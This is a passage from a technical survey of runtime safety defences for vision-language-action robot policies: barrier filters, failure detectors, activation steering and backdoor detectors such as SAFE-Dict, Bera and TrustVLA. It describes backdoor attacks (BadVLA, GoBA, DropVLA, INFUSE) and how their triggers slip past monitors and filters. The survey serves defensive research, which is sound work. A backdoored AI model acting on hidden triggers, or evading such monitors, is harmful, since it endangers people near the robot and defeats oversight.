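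h(t+1) ≥ (1 − γ) h(t)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With γ = 0.1, the gripper may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in one step. If the robot takes 20 steps a second, its speed towards the hand cannot exceed 2h metres per second. Now let the policy ask for 0.6 metres per second, straight at a hand that is not moving:

| Distance to hand | Margin h | Fastest approach allowed | What the filter does |
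|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 30 cm | 0.60 m/s | Leaves the movement alone |
| 30 cm | 10 cm | 0.20 m/s | Cuts the speed to a third |
| 22 cm | 2 cm | 0.04 m/s | Almost stops the gripper |
| 20 cm | 0 cm | 0 m/s | Allows no further approach |

The gripper slows down smoothly and never crosses the limit, because each step leaves at least nine tenths of the margin. It can still move sideways or away. In general, the filter looks for the permitted movement closest to the one the policy proposed:

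minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the rule for every obstacle

where u is the movement the robot will make. Standard software solves this in milliseconds. If no movement satisfies all the rules, the robot stops.

If the hand in the example moves towards the gripper at 0.1 metres per second, the gripper may approach at only 0.1 metres per second from 30 cm away, and at 22 cm it has to retreat at 0.06 metres per second. The filter therefore needs the hand's position at every step and, ideally, its speed. The example assumes that the arm changes speed instantly, which a heavy arm cannot do.

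A filter also has to distinguish obstacles from objects the robot is meant to touch. If it kept the gripper away from everything, the robot could never pick anything up. Earlier filters, such as the one in *VLSA*, used a vision-language model to identify the obstacle only at the start of a rollout, because the model was too slow to run at every step. That information goes out of date as soon as something moves.

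Park, Zhang and colleagues (*Your Model Already Knows*, 2026) found a faster way to identify the target. VLA models contain many attention heads, components that give different weights to different parts of the input. In π0.5, one of these heads reliably gives the most weight to the object the robot is about to handle. The filter, KNOWS, adds up the weight this head gives each object over recent images, then divides by the object's area so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, KNOWS treats it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle.

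At the start of a rollout, KNOWS fits an ellipsoid around each object and around the gripper. It then updates their positions at every step and applies the barrier rule. All this takes 49 milliseconds on a workstation with two high-end graphics cards, just within the 50 available at 20 steps a second. Reading the attention takes less than one millisecond of that.

Park and colleagues tested KNOWS with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO and added a moving obstacle to the benchmark. They compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's exact starting position from the simulator but never updated it. Each cell below gives the collision rate, then the safe success rate, averaged over the four task suites.

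| Obstacle | No filter | Position fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, close to the target | 87.6% / 11.5% | 17.8% / 63.1% | 23.6% / 59.9% |
| Still, in the robot's path | 77.0% / 20.0% | 23.9% / 55.6% | 31.3% / 53.8% |
| Moving | 76.3% / 21.4% | 70.8% / 25.5% | 26.9% / 55.8% |

KNOWS did slightly worse than a filter with perfect initial information when obstacles stayed still, and far better when they moved. Even so, the robot hit something in more than a quarter of rollouts with moving obstacles. Some collisions happen because KNOWS protects only the gripper, so the elbow or upper arm can knock things over. Others come from errors in locating objects. Park and colleagues simplified the barrier function and describe it as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate. Its rule has no term for the obstacle's own speed.

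KNOWS also loses some of the independence that makes a separate check useful, because it relies on the policy's attention to decide what the gripper may touch. If a backdoor made the policy reach for the wrong object, KNOWS would probably classify that object as the target. Its rules cover where the gripper may go, but it passes the command to open or close the gripper through unchanged, so it would not stop the robot from dropping a knife.

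### Failure detectors: noticing that the task is going wrong

A robot can fail a task without hitting anything, for example by closing its gripper on empty air and then moving to the basket without the object. A failure detector estimates during the rollout whether the task is going wrong, so that the robot can stop or ask for help.

The detector in *SAFE* (2025) checks the VLA model's activations for signs of failure. In rollouts of several LIBERO tasks, the activations moved into the same region when the robot was failing, whatever the task. In one example, they entered this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot halfway through the task. This suggested that one detector could cover many tasks, including some it was not trained on.

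SAFE is a probe, a very small network that reads activations from the robot model's last layer and outputs a failure score at each step. Training it requires recordings of successful and failed rollouts, but not labels for when each failure began. The probe adds less than a millisecond per model call. One version sums its outputs over the rollout, so scores rise even when the rollout succeeds, and a fixed alarm threshold would either miss early failures or raise false alarms later.

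*SAFE* therefore sets a threshold that changes with time, using a method called functional conformal prediction. The tester runs the probe on a set of successful rollouts and records how the score develops in each. From these curves the method computes an average μ_t for each time t and a band of width h_t above it. The alarm threshold is

δ_t = μ_t + h_t

and the band is wide enough that a new successful rollout stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability at least 1 − α. The operator chooses α. Setting it to 0.1 means that at most about one successful rollout in ten should raise a false alarm.

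This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new rollout must be like another draw from the same pool as the calibration rollouts. It also covers only false alarms. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it, so it sets no minimum on how many failures the detector will catch, let alone how many backdoor triggers.

SAFE tests its probe on tasks left out of training, such as three of the ten in LIBERO-10. It reports ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50%. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the simpler version of the probe averaged 81.4% on the tasks it had trained on and 78.0% on new ones. The best alternative, which compares activations directly with stored examples, scored 73.9% on new tasks. Methods based on the model's confidence in its own output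 did little better than guessing.

The small drop on new tasks is encouraging, but 78% is modest for a safety device, and it is an average of results ranging from 73% to 85%. On a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, the same version of SAFE again did best among the methods tested, and it raised alarms when the policy froze or an object slipped out of the gripper. *SAFE* does not establish whether a probe trained on one type of robot would work on another.

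### Detecting failure without examples of failure

Collecting failed rollouts on a real robot can break things, and no collection will cover every way to fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) calibrates its detector, FIPER, only on successful rollouts. FIPER raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and, at the same time, its predicted actions are scattered.

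FIPER measures how unfamiliar an observation is using two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful rollouts. Their outputs are close on similar observations and further apart on unfamiliar ones, so FIPER uses the distance between the outputs as its score.

For the second signal, FIPER samples many action chunks from the policy for the same observation and measures their entropy, which is low when the chunks cluster around a few clear options. Variance would be misleading because it can be high even when every sampled action is reasonable. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the sampled movements may be far apart, but their entropy stays low as long as each one goes clearly one way or the other.

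Römer and colleagues add up each score over a short window and raise an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds, because policies often cope with new scenes and may hesitate briefly in successful rollouts. Requiring both also keeps the conformal bound on false alarms, since the combination cannot raise an alarm more often than either signal alone. In five simulated and real environments, FIPER was more accurate and warned earlier than the methods they compared it with.

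The repeated sampling slows down a large VLA model. In *SAFE*'s tests, π0 took about 1.5 times as long to generate ten samples as to generate one, and π0-FAST, a variant of the same model, took 2.2 times as long. A version of the two-network method also transferred poorly to new tasks in these tests, scoring 66.0% on them compared with 74.6% on familiar ones.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, keep the idea of two signals but make both cheap. Theirs come from computations the robot mostly does anyway. The first is the distance between the model's current last-layer activations f and those it produced on its fine-tuning data, with mean μ and covariance Σ:

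(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the activations normally vary little. The other signal compares successive action chunks. A robot often carries out only part of a chunk before computing the next, so both chunks contain predictions for the same moments. If the predicted gripper positions keep differing, the policy is probably failing. The score adjusts for the robot's speed because a difference of one centimetre matters more during a delicate insertion than during a fast sweep.

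VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its threshold, whereas FIPER requires both. Seligmann and colleagues found that the two signals catch different failures. Disagreement between chunks indicates jerky, erratic motion, while unusual activations indicate a robot that keeps repeating the same useless movement smoothly. FIPER could miss the second case because the actions are not scattered. Accepting either signal produces more false alarms, since two signals with a 5% false-alarm rate each could together reach 10%.

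Performance was measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that catches every failure with no false alarms. On six real tasks with two VLA models, the scores ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. On LIBERO-Plus, VLA-FAIL averaged 0.94 with the model X-VLA but 0.72 with π0.5. It was often as good as methods that need 32 action samples, and it added 3 milliseconds per call for X-VLA and 1 millisecond for π0.5.

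Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which both activations and actions remain consistent, such as a robot that confidently ignores its instruction. GoBA's effect also fits this description. The distance signal may also miss triggered scenes if the fine-tuning data contains an attacker's examples, because those scenes may then count as familiar. The comparison between chunks covers only the gripper's position and is heavily smoothed over time, so it would not detect the sudden gripper opening that DropVLA causes.

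### When the room changes

A detector calibrated in a tidy laboratory may have to work in a cluttered kitchen, where exchangeability no longer holds and α no longer limits the false-alarm rate. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE under such changes, including added objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. They then added rollouts with deliberate changes like these to both the probe's training data and the calibration set.

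The table gives F1 (maximum 1), which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Rajaprakash and colleagues averaged it over nine settings of α. They also included a trivial detector that always predicts failure.

| Setting | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
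| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every setting, and varying both images and instructions worked better than varying only one of them. On the real robot, however, SAFE scored lower than the trivial detector with both models, and SAFECAST scored lower than it with π0. This does not make the trivial detector useful, because constant alarms get a high F1 score when most rollouts fail. But it does suggest that SAFE's performance in familiar conditions is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

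Rajaprakash and colleagues also report ROC-AUC values of 0.26 to 0.59 for SAFE and 0.38 to 0.80 for SAFECAST. These values are not comparable with the 78% in *SAFE*, because they come from only nine alarm levels and leave out part of the curve. This method gives the trivial detector a score of 0, whereas the usual calculation would give it 0.5.

SAFECAST does not restore the conformal guarantee. It helps mainly with changes that someone thought to include, such as clutter, odd lighting and paraphrased instructions, and not with an unknown trigger.

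## Internal intervention: changing activations while the robot acts

SAFE's probe only reads a model's activations. Internal intervention changes them during the model call, so that the model outputs a different action chunk.

Suppose someone tries to trick a robot into putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove. A guardrail may miss the danger if the instruction is well disguised, and an action filter is not designed to detect it. Before the arm moves, the model combines the instruction and the camera image into one set of numbers that reflects both the can and the stove. The owner can edit those numbers without retraining the model. If the edited quantity has a name such as "gasoline", an engineer can also check afterwards what the defence changed. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) also argue in *SAFE-Dict* that this approach suits robots better than chatbots, because physics limits what a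 robot can do, so the list of dangerous concepts is fairly short.

### SAFE-Dict: shrinking the harmful part of an activation

SAFE-Dict treats an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and looks for the direction that corresponds to each concept. First, a vision-language model lists the objects in the robot's training images and instructions. For each of 128 concepts, a language model then writes 40 sentences in the style of robot instructions, such as "Carry the empty gasoline can to the refill station." It also gives each concept a harmfulness weight w between 0 and 1.

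The robot model processes each sentence together with an image, and the defender records the activation in the last layer before the actions. Principal component analysis then finds the direction u that best accounts for the 40 activations. The theoretical analysis in *SAFE-Dict* does not subtract the average activation first, as standard principal component analysis does. Subtracting it would remove much of what the sentences have in common.

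While the robot works, the method expresses each new activation h as a sum of a few of these directions:

z* = argmin_z ‖h − Dz‖² + a‖z‖₁ + b‖z‖²

The columns of D are the concept directions, and z holds one coefficient per concept. The first term makes the sum match the activation, the second pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and the third keeps the result stable when two directions are similar. The harm score adds up the coefficients of the harmful concepts, each multiplied by its weight:

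s = Σ w_i |z_i*|

If s is below a threshold τ, nothing changes. Above it, the method picks the k concepts that contribute most to the score, multiplies their coefficients by 1 − γ to get z′, and rebuilds the activation:

h_new = Dz′ + (h − Dz*)

The term in brackets is the part of the activation that the dictionary cannot express, and the method puts it back unchanged. The default settings are τ = 0.85, k = 8 and γ = 0.6.

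An invented example with three concepts and k = 1 shows the effect:

| Concept | Harm weight | Coefficient | Contribution to score | Coefficient after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Stove | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Gasoline | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

The score of 1.02 is above the threshold, which neither the stove nor the gasoline would have crossed alone. The method therefore shrinks the gasoline coefficient, which lowers the score to 0.59. The model then computes its action from the changed activation, but the method does not specify what the robot should do instead.

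### What SAFE-Dict achieved

Wen and colleagues made a benchmark, Libero-Harm, by rewriting LIBERO instructions to make the tasks dangerous, for example by specifying that the mug going into the microwave is metal. They compared SAFE-Dict with adding a written safety reminder to the instruction.

| Model | Defence | Harmful tasks completed | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 84.7% | 78.6% |
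| OpenVLA | Safety reminder | 41.2% | 67.4% |
| OpenVLA | SAFE-Dict | 7.8% | 75.8% |
| π0.5 | None | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| π0.5 | Safety reminder | 44.5% | 69.2% |
| π0.5 | SAFE-Dict | 9.1% | 76.9% |

This is a large reduction in harm, with a loss of about three points on clean tasks. But the measure is generous, because a robot that dropped the gasoline can halfway to the stove would count as a success for the defence. The hazards are also explicit in the instructions, in words such as "poisoned" and "gasoline-filled", so a simple keyword filter might have done well too. The benchmark results do not include one.

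The jailbreak tests used vision-language models that write plans or decisions, so they provide little evidence about end-to-end VLA models. On the BadRobot suite, attack success fell from 73.8% to 6.3% with Llama-3.2-Vision and from 29.5% to 5.4% with Qwen2-VL. Against RoboPAIR, it fell from 50.3% to 19.5%, barely lower than the 20.3% with an existing defence.

On IS-Bench, a set of longer household tasks in which dangers arise partway through, task success fell from 66.5% to 59.2% while "safe success" rose from 27.3% to 72.5%. Under Wen and colleagues' definitions, safe success cannot exceed task success, so the 72.5% must be a share of something other than all tasks.

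It is unclear how much of the protection comes from identifying which concepts are dangerous. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the weights among the harmful concepts, harmful completions on Libero-Harm rose only from 7.8% to 13.1%. When they gave every concept the same weight, including harmless ones such as bowls, the rate was 8.4%. The correct weights mattered more for usefulness, since equal weights cut task success on IS-Bench from 59.2% to 52.1%.

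Results were better in another test, where shrinking only the relevant concept (knife, scissors, bleach bottle or gasoline) cut harmful completions by an average of 57 percentage points and success on similar harmless tasks by only 1.4 points. But the edit presumably seldom switches on in harmless tasks, so success on them would barely fall whichever direction it shrank. Shrinking "towel" in the gasoline tasks would have been a better control.

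### Sparse autoencoders: directions learned without labels

SAFE-Dict can use only the concepts on its list. A sparse autoencoder instead learns directions from recorded activations, without labels. The need for one comes from superposition: a model keeps track of more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities. The autoencoder converts the activation h into a much sparser list z, usually a longer one, and then rebuilds the activation from it:

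h ≈ b + Σ z_i d_i

Each entry z_i is a feature, and d_i is its direction. Training makes the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible while leaving most features at zero. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, allowed an average of 64 active features at a time. To edit a chosen set S of features, they scale them by a factor α:

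h_new = h + (α − 1) Σ_{i∈S} z_i d_i

An α of 0 removes the features, 1 leaves them unchanged and 2 doubles them. SAFE-Dict's edit has the same form with α = 0.4.

Both methods leave the rest of the activation untouched, which is an important precaution. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations at layer 16 with rebuilt ones that captured 99.9% of the variance, task success fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 discrete values, so a tiny error can make it choose the wrong one, and the robot tends to stall.

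Features come without labels, so Jin and colleagues looked for important ones by picking out recurring events in recorded rollouts, such as a grasp or a release, and ranking features by how sharply their activity changed at those moments. They then removed the top features one at a time while the robot worked. The table shows average task success.

| Where the edit took place | No edit | Event-related feature removed | Random feature removed |
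|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action part, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5, action part, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 89.3% |

So the same edit can do almost nothing in one part of a model and disable the robot in another. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found a similar split across five VLA models. Removing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations tested, depending on the model. But in most layers of the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 that produce actions, at least 40% of removals cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more.

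The strength of the intervention, α, is just as hard to set. In π0.5's action part, success jumped from near zero to normal over a narrow range of α, which left little room for gradual control. The features also weren't specific to one task. When Jin and colleagues suppressed a feature they had selected for one task, OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 points on that task and 17.3 on a different one, probably because both depend on shared skills such as grasping. Suppressing such a feature to stop a robot taking a knife would also interfere with harmless tasks such as picking up soup.

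### COAST: steering towards success

A steering vector is a simpler tool. The defender subtracts the average activation in one group of rollouts from the average in another, then adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while the robot runs. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* that a single direction is too crude, because success and failure differ along several directions.

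COAST records activations from successful and failed rollouts and builds a filter, or conceptor, for each group. In a direction where the activations have variance v, the filter keeps a share v / (v + c), where c is a constant, so it passes directions with a lot of variation and suppresses the rest. COAST then combines the two filters to favour directions that matter in successes and not in failures. If a direction has share p in the success filter and q in the failure filter, and the filters have the same axes, the combined share is

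m = 1 / (1/p + 1/(1 − q) − 1)

and COAST multiplies the activation in that direction by (1 − β) + βm, where β sets the strength. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, m is 0.73. With p and q both 0.9, m is only 0.10. At β = 0.3, the activation keeps 92% of its size in the first direction and 73% in the second.

Miao and colleagues fitted the filters on 15 rollouts per task and tested them on 30 new ones. On LIBERO-10, π0.5's success rose from 43% to 80%, compared with 47% for a single steering vector and 60% for steering with sparse autoencoder features. They used an early version of the model because a fully trained one rarely fails on LIBERO. COAST also raised success by an average of 40 percentage points on three real-arm tasks that they had not trained π0.5 on. The model evidently contained useful information that its actions did not reflect until its activations were edited.

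### When a bad edit moves a real arm

Badly chosen edits are more dangerous in a robot than in a chatbot because they can make an arm swing instead of just producing nonsense text. Jin and colleagues tested their edits on a real arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips. Changing features in the last layer of π0.5's action part altered how close the arm came to the chips named in the instruction, while edits to earlier layers had noisier effects. They kept the edits within a restricted range because aggressive or badly tuned edits can cause large movements that endanger the robot and people nearby. In simulation, removing a single feature had destabilised the arm until time ran out. Jin and colleagues leave safe limits for physical robots to future work.

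An edit can also produce smooth movements that ignore what is in front of the robot. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task on a real UR10e arm and inserted them while the arm was supposed to do another. The arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. When they moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 attempts and closed its gripper there, whether or not there was anything to grasp.

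SAFE-Dict's edit is much milder than replacing whole activations, but it was tested on VLA models only in simulation. An owner using it on a real arm would still want an action filter to check the resulting movement. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes adjusting the strength of an edit during the rollout, which may reduce the damage to task success but does not physically limit the movement. Miao and colleagues also warn that someone could use their method to steer a robot towards failure, which would be hard to detect from the robot's actions alone. They recommend recording every edit in use.

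### Whether a named direction controls the robot

A direction in activation space may correlate with a behaviour without controlling it. A probe can then detect the concept accurately even though changing activations along that direction has no effect or a different effect. Grant and colleagues could classify the type of instruction from late-layer activations with over 99% accuracy, although the instruction had little effect on what the robots did when the scene made the task obvious.

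In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) tried to make a robot carry objects higher by fixing 20 neurons associated with the word "up" at a high value. On two bowl-moving tasks, the robot carried the bowl slightly lower. Success on eight other tasks fell from 96% to 63%, and to 2% at twice the strength. The model was capable of carrying the bowl higher, since training just 256 parameters raised it by at least 12 centimetres on the same two tasks, with 92% success.

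In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) looked for where an edit could change a robot's goal. A probe could read OpenVLA's goal from its last layer. But when they added fixed steering vectors at layers 12 to 20, or changed activations there once before the model began to output an action, the robot did not switch to the other task in any of 158 rollouts. A vector applied to the instruction at layer 8 made it switch in 12 of 18 rollouts. OpenVLA produces each action as a series of numbers, and the later ones can still draw on the unedited instruction. In one test, changing the goal at layer 16 altered the first number almost completely and the others hardly at all.

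The internal probe and an external one that used only the camera image and the words of the instruction did about equally well at detecting that a robot had not followed a changed instruction (ROC-AUC of 94% and 92%). This weakens the argument that danger is easier to detect inside the model, at least for simple goals in a single simulated scene.

The best reply is to test each feature's name before relying on it. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) give a feature a name such as "arm going down next" only if the description fits nearly every time the feature is active, and they keep the name only if it also holds in new rollouts. They then fix the feature at a high value and watch how the arm moves. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved as named from at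 most 25% to at least 92%. Random features of equal size had no such effect.

Similar evidence comes from a navigation robot. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a steering vector computed in simulation made the model reason before acting as much as 100% of the time, up from 3%. With random vectors, it did so 3% of the time or less. The steering vector also helped in over 40 real-world trials, but a human operator had to notice each failure before switching it on.

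Some directions control behaviour, but this has to be shown for each one. The good results concern movements and reasoning, and a concept like "the arm goes down" is much closer to the model's output than one like "gasoline". SAFE-Dict may still work without precise control, because making a robot fail at a harmful task is easier than making it do a different one. Jin and colleagues found that even random directions can disrupt a policy. In π0.5's action part, suppressing a selected feature cut success from 99% to 77%, and edits of the same size in random directions cut it to 89%.

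### The defender has to name the harm first

An edit takes effect within the same model call, so it could in principle stop even DropVLA in time. But it works only if the harm appears along a direction that the defender has already named and marked as dangerous. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that hazards outside the dictionary may go undetected, and they did not test a backdoor. Protection was weaker even when the dictionary was built for a different set of household hazards. A vision-language model completed 27.6% of the harmful tasks in Libero-Harm with a dictionary made for IS-Bench, compared with 10.9% with one made for Libero-Harm.

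GoBA might set off SAFE-Dict by chance, because its trigger box carries a toxicity label and "toxic" is one of SAFE-Dict's example concepts. INFUSE's blue mug would not be on any list of dangerous objects. There may be no hazardous object or word when BadVLA sends the arm away from its target, or when the arm's starting position triggers a backdoor.

DropVLA poses a different problem because opening the gripper is harmful only at the wrong moment. A defender could easily find and name a feature for this action, but a fixed harm weight cannot distinguish a harmful opening from the normal ones the robot needs whenever it puts something down.

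COAST doesn't need named concepts, but it needs failed rollouts, and the owner will have none caused by the trigger. Ordinary failures might be a partial substitute. Miao and colleagues found that failures in different tasks often share directions, and that a filter fitted on one task could improve performance on another. The filter might therefore weaken BadVLA's failures if they share those directions, but nobody has shown that they do. It would be less likely to help against GoBA, whose effect looks more like a success. Detectors fitted to clean activations need neither named concepts nor failed rollouts, but they flag unusual activations without identifying which direction to shrink.

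## Detectors built to catch an active backdoor

When a trigger appears, a backdoored model acts differently from how it otherwise would have. Its weights are the same, so its computation must have changed somewhere between the input and the action. People who want a separate defence for backdoors build on this argument. The owner can record the model's computation on clean rollouts and fit a detector to the recordings. The detector needs no list of triggers or hazards, because it only has to flag departures from the model's usual computation.

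Defences designed for other dangers can miss a backdoor because each of the robot's movements may be allowed. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a robot that drops a workpiece, inserts a battery backwards or puts an object in the wrong container, all without exceeding its torque and force limits.

The general idea came from outside robotics. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates it with a camera that shows a diamond in a vault. Normally the picture looks that way because the diamond is there. On new footage, a monitor would test whether the diamond's presence still explains the picture or whether something else does, such as tampering with the camera.

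Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, turn this into a working test. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how its loss, a measure of error, changes on trusted examples and on the new input. If the model handles the new input the same way as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together. A low average correlation suggests that the model is using a different mechanism. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method averaged a defence effectiveness rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method. In language models, it separated triggered from clean inputs with a ROC-AUC of at least 98%.

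Keenan and colleagues deliberately avoid using activations, because an attacker can sometimes cause harmful behaviour while the activations look normal. Every detector that reads activations has this weakness, including the three detectors for robots described below.

The basic argument also has a gap. A trigger must change the computation, but any new object in the scene changes it too, even in a model with no backdoor. A detector is useful only if the trigger's effect stands out from ordinary variation, and only experiments can show whether it does.

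### Compressing the image or adding noise

A simpler defence skips detection and slightly alters every camera image to try to destroy the trigger. JPEG compression can remove a trigger made of faint noise because it discards fine detail that people hardly see. In *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), compression cut the attack success rate of an ordinary noise trigger in an image classifier from 100% to 6.63%. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) also reports that earlier invisible triggers fail under compression. The method takes very little computation and requires no access to the model's weights or activations.

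A mug or a labelled box is much harder to remove, because compression strong enough to hide it would also hide the can of soup. *BadVLA* tested both methods on LIBERO, as did Zhou and colleagues for INFUSE. The table gives attack success rates at the strongest settings tested.

| Backdoor | No defence | JPEG compression | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| INFUSE | 95.3% | 87.5% | 91.5% |

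Even these small drops overstate the protection, because both papers use the formula that lowers the score when clean performance falls. Triggered success, calculated from BadVLA's published figures, was still zero at both settings, so the whole drop came from the robot doing its clean tasks slightly worse. *TrustVLA* repeated the tests at the same settings using a measure without this penalty, and attack success stayed at 100% for both backdoors. Noise also cut clean success on LIBERO-10 from about 93% to 85%.

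Results for other backdoors are similar. In *ATAAT* (2026), which uses a physical trigger, attack success was still 91.6% with compression and 87.9% with noise. A defence that alters the model's internal activations reduced it to 45.2%. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports a larger effect from mild treatment. Mild compression lowered attack success from 86.4% to 75.2%, and mild blurring lowered it to 72.6%. But blurring also reduced clean success from 95.2% to 91.0%, and the paper attributes part of the drop in attack success to a general loss of skill. Compression also failed in *State Backdoor*, where the trigger is the arm's starting position, so the image contains no trigger to remove.

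### Bera: redrawing the suspicious part of the image

Altering only the small region containing the trigger would damage the robot's view less than altering the whole image, but the defender first has to find that region. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the model's attention. Attention was similar for clean and triggered images in the early layers, but in the later layers the trigger drew it away from the objects the robot was supposed to handle.

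Their defence, Bera, works on image tokens. A VLA model cuts each camera image into a grid of small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Bera computes the mean and covariance of the last-layer tokens from about a fifth of the robot's successful clean rollouts. For each token in a new image, it calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean, as the failure detector VLA-FAIL also does. Bera applies this measure to each patch separately, so a high value also indicates where in the image the problem is. It flags every patch whose distance exceeds a threshold set from clean data.

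Some harmless patches will have unusual tokens too, so Bera checks attention next. In each layer from the middle of the network to the end, it sorts the patches into six clusters by how much attention they receive and keeps the cluster with the most. A patch counts as suspicious only if it is in one of the kept clusters and has an unusual token. Li and colleagues chose six clusters to match the six joints of the robot arm, though the number of joints has no obvious connection with how attention spreads over an image.

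Bera then masks the suspicious patches and redraws them with a separate image model, which has learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures from what surrounds them. The policy computes its action from the redrawn image, and its weights stay the same.

Li and colleagues tested Bera on real robots with OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, a model for robot hands. The trigger, a checkerboard covering 10% of the view, made the robot do something dangerous, such as hit the table or a teddy bear. Each cell below gives the share of 30 trials in which this happened with no defence, with DeDe and with Bera, in that order. DeDe is an earlier method that masks random parts of the image.

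| Task | OpenVLA | DexGraspVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a drink can | 96.7% / 63.3% / 6.7% | 96.7% / 60.0% / 3.3% |
| Lift a cube | 93.3% / 46.7% / 3.3% | 90.0% / 53.3% / 10.0% |
| Pull out a tissue | 93.3% / 43.3% / 3.3% | 93.3% / 23.3% / 13.3% |
| Shake hands | 90.0% / 43.3% / 6.7% | 93.3% / 20.0% / 6.7% |

Clean success fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, or one trial in 30. Stopping the dangerous action is easier than getting the robot back to its task, but Bera often did both. With the trigger present, DexGraspVLA completed its original task in an average of 74% of trials with Bera, compared with 34% with DeDe.

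The distance measure contributed most to Bera's performance. Li and colleagues scored each version of Bera by averaging its clean success rate and the share of attacks it stopped. The full method scored 87.5. The score fell to 78.8 without the attention check, to 68.3 when blank patches replaced the redrawn ones, and to 57.5 when Bera chose patches without the distance measure.

These are strong results on physical hardware, but the tasks were short. Each of the robot's training examples pairs one image, taken before the arm moves, with the joint movements that follow, so the tests show little about a trigger that appears halfway through a long task. The paper's four measures also omit the false-alarm rate and the time the redrawing takes.

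Li and colleagues claim that Bera removes localised visual triggers when the owner can read the model's tokens and attention. They also tried a round block and a red bottle cap as triggers. The bottle cap was harder to remove, they suggest, because it fits naturally into the scene. Everyday triggers such as INFUSE's blue mug may pose the same problem.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tried a related method on two industrial arms. Their defence uses clean demonstrations to identify the parts of the image that matter for the task, and leaves them unchanged. In the rest of the image, it looks for regions that attract the policy's attention and erases them before the policy receives the image. In a screw-sorting task, the trigger was an ordinary workshop object that made the robot drop a screw. With the defence running, the robot completed the task in all five triggered rollouts, although the attacker's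 intended result still occurred in one of them.

Five rollouts are too few to estimate a success rate. The speed test is more informative. In ten minutes, an arm controlled by a small onboard computer completed 29 cycles with the defence and 32 without it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method searches only the background, so it would miss a trigger attached to the workpiece or the arm, and that it does not cover triggers in the instruction.

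### TrustVLA: testing whether a region causes the anomaly

A region can attract a model's attention without being a trigger. Any good model attends to the bowl that the robot is about to pick up, and painting over the bowl would ruin the task. *TrustVLA* therefore also tests a candidate region by masking it and running the model again. It treats the region as a trigger only if the model's internal state returns to normal.

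To measure the internal state, TrustVLA uses the language-model head, the last part of a language model, which turns activations into a score for each of the V words or word pieces in its vocabulary. The head normally processes only the final layer, but TrustVLA applies it to every token in every layer. It then treats the exponential of each score as evidence e_k for that word and calculates an uncertainty:

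S = Σ (e_k + 1) = E + V

U = V / (S + V) = V / (E + 2V)

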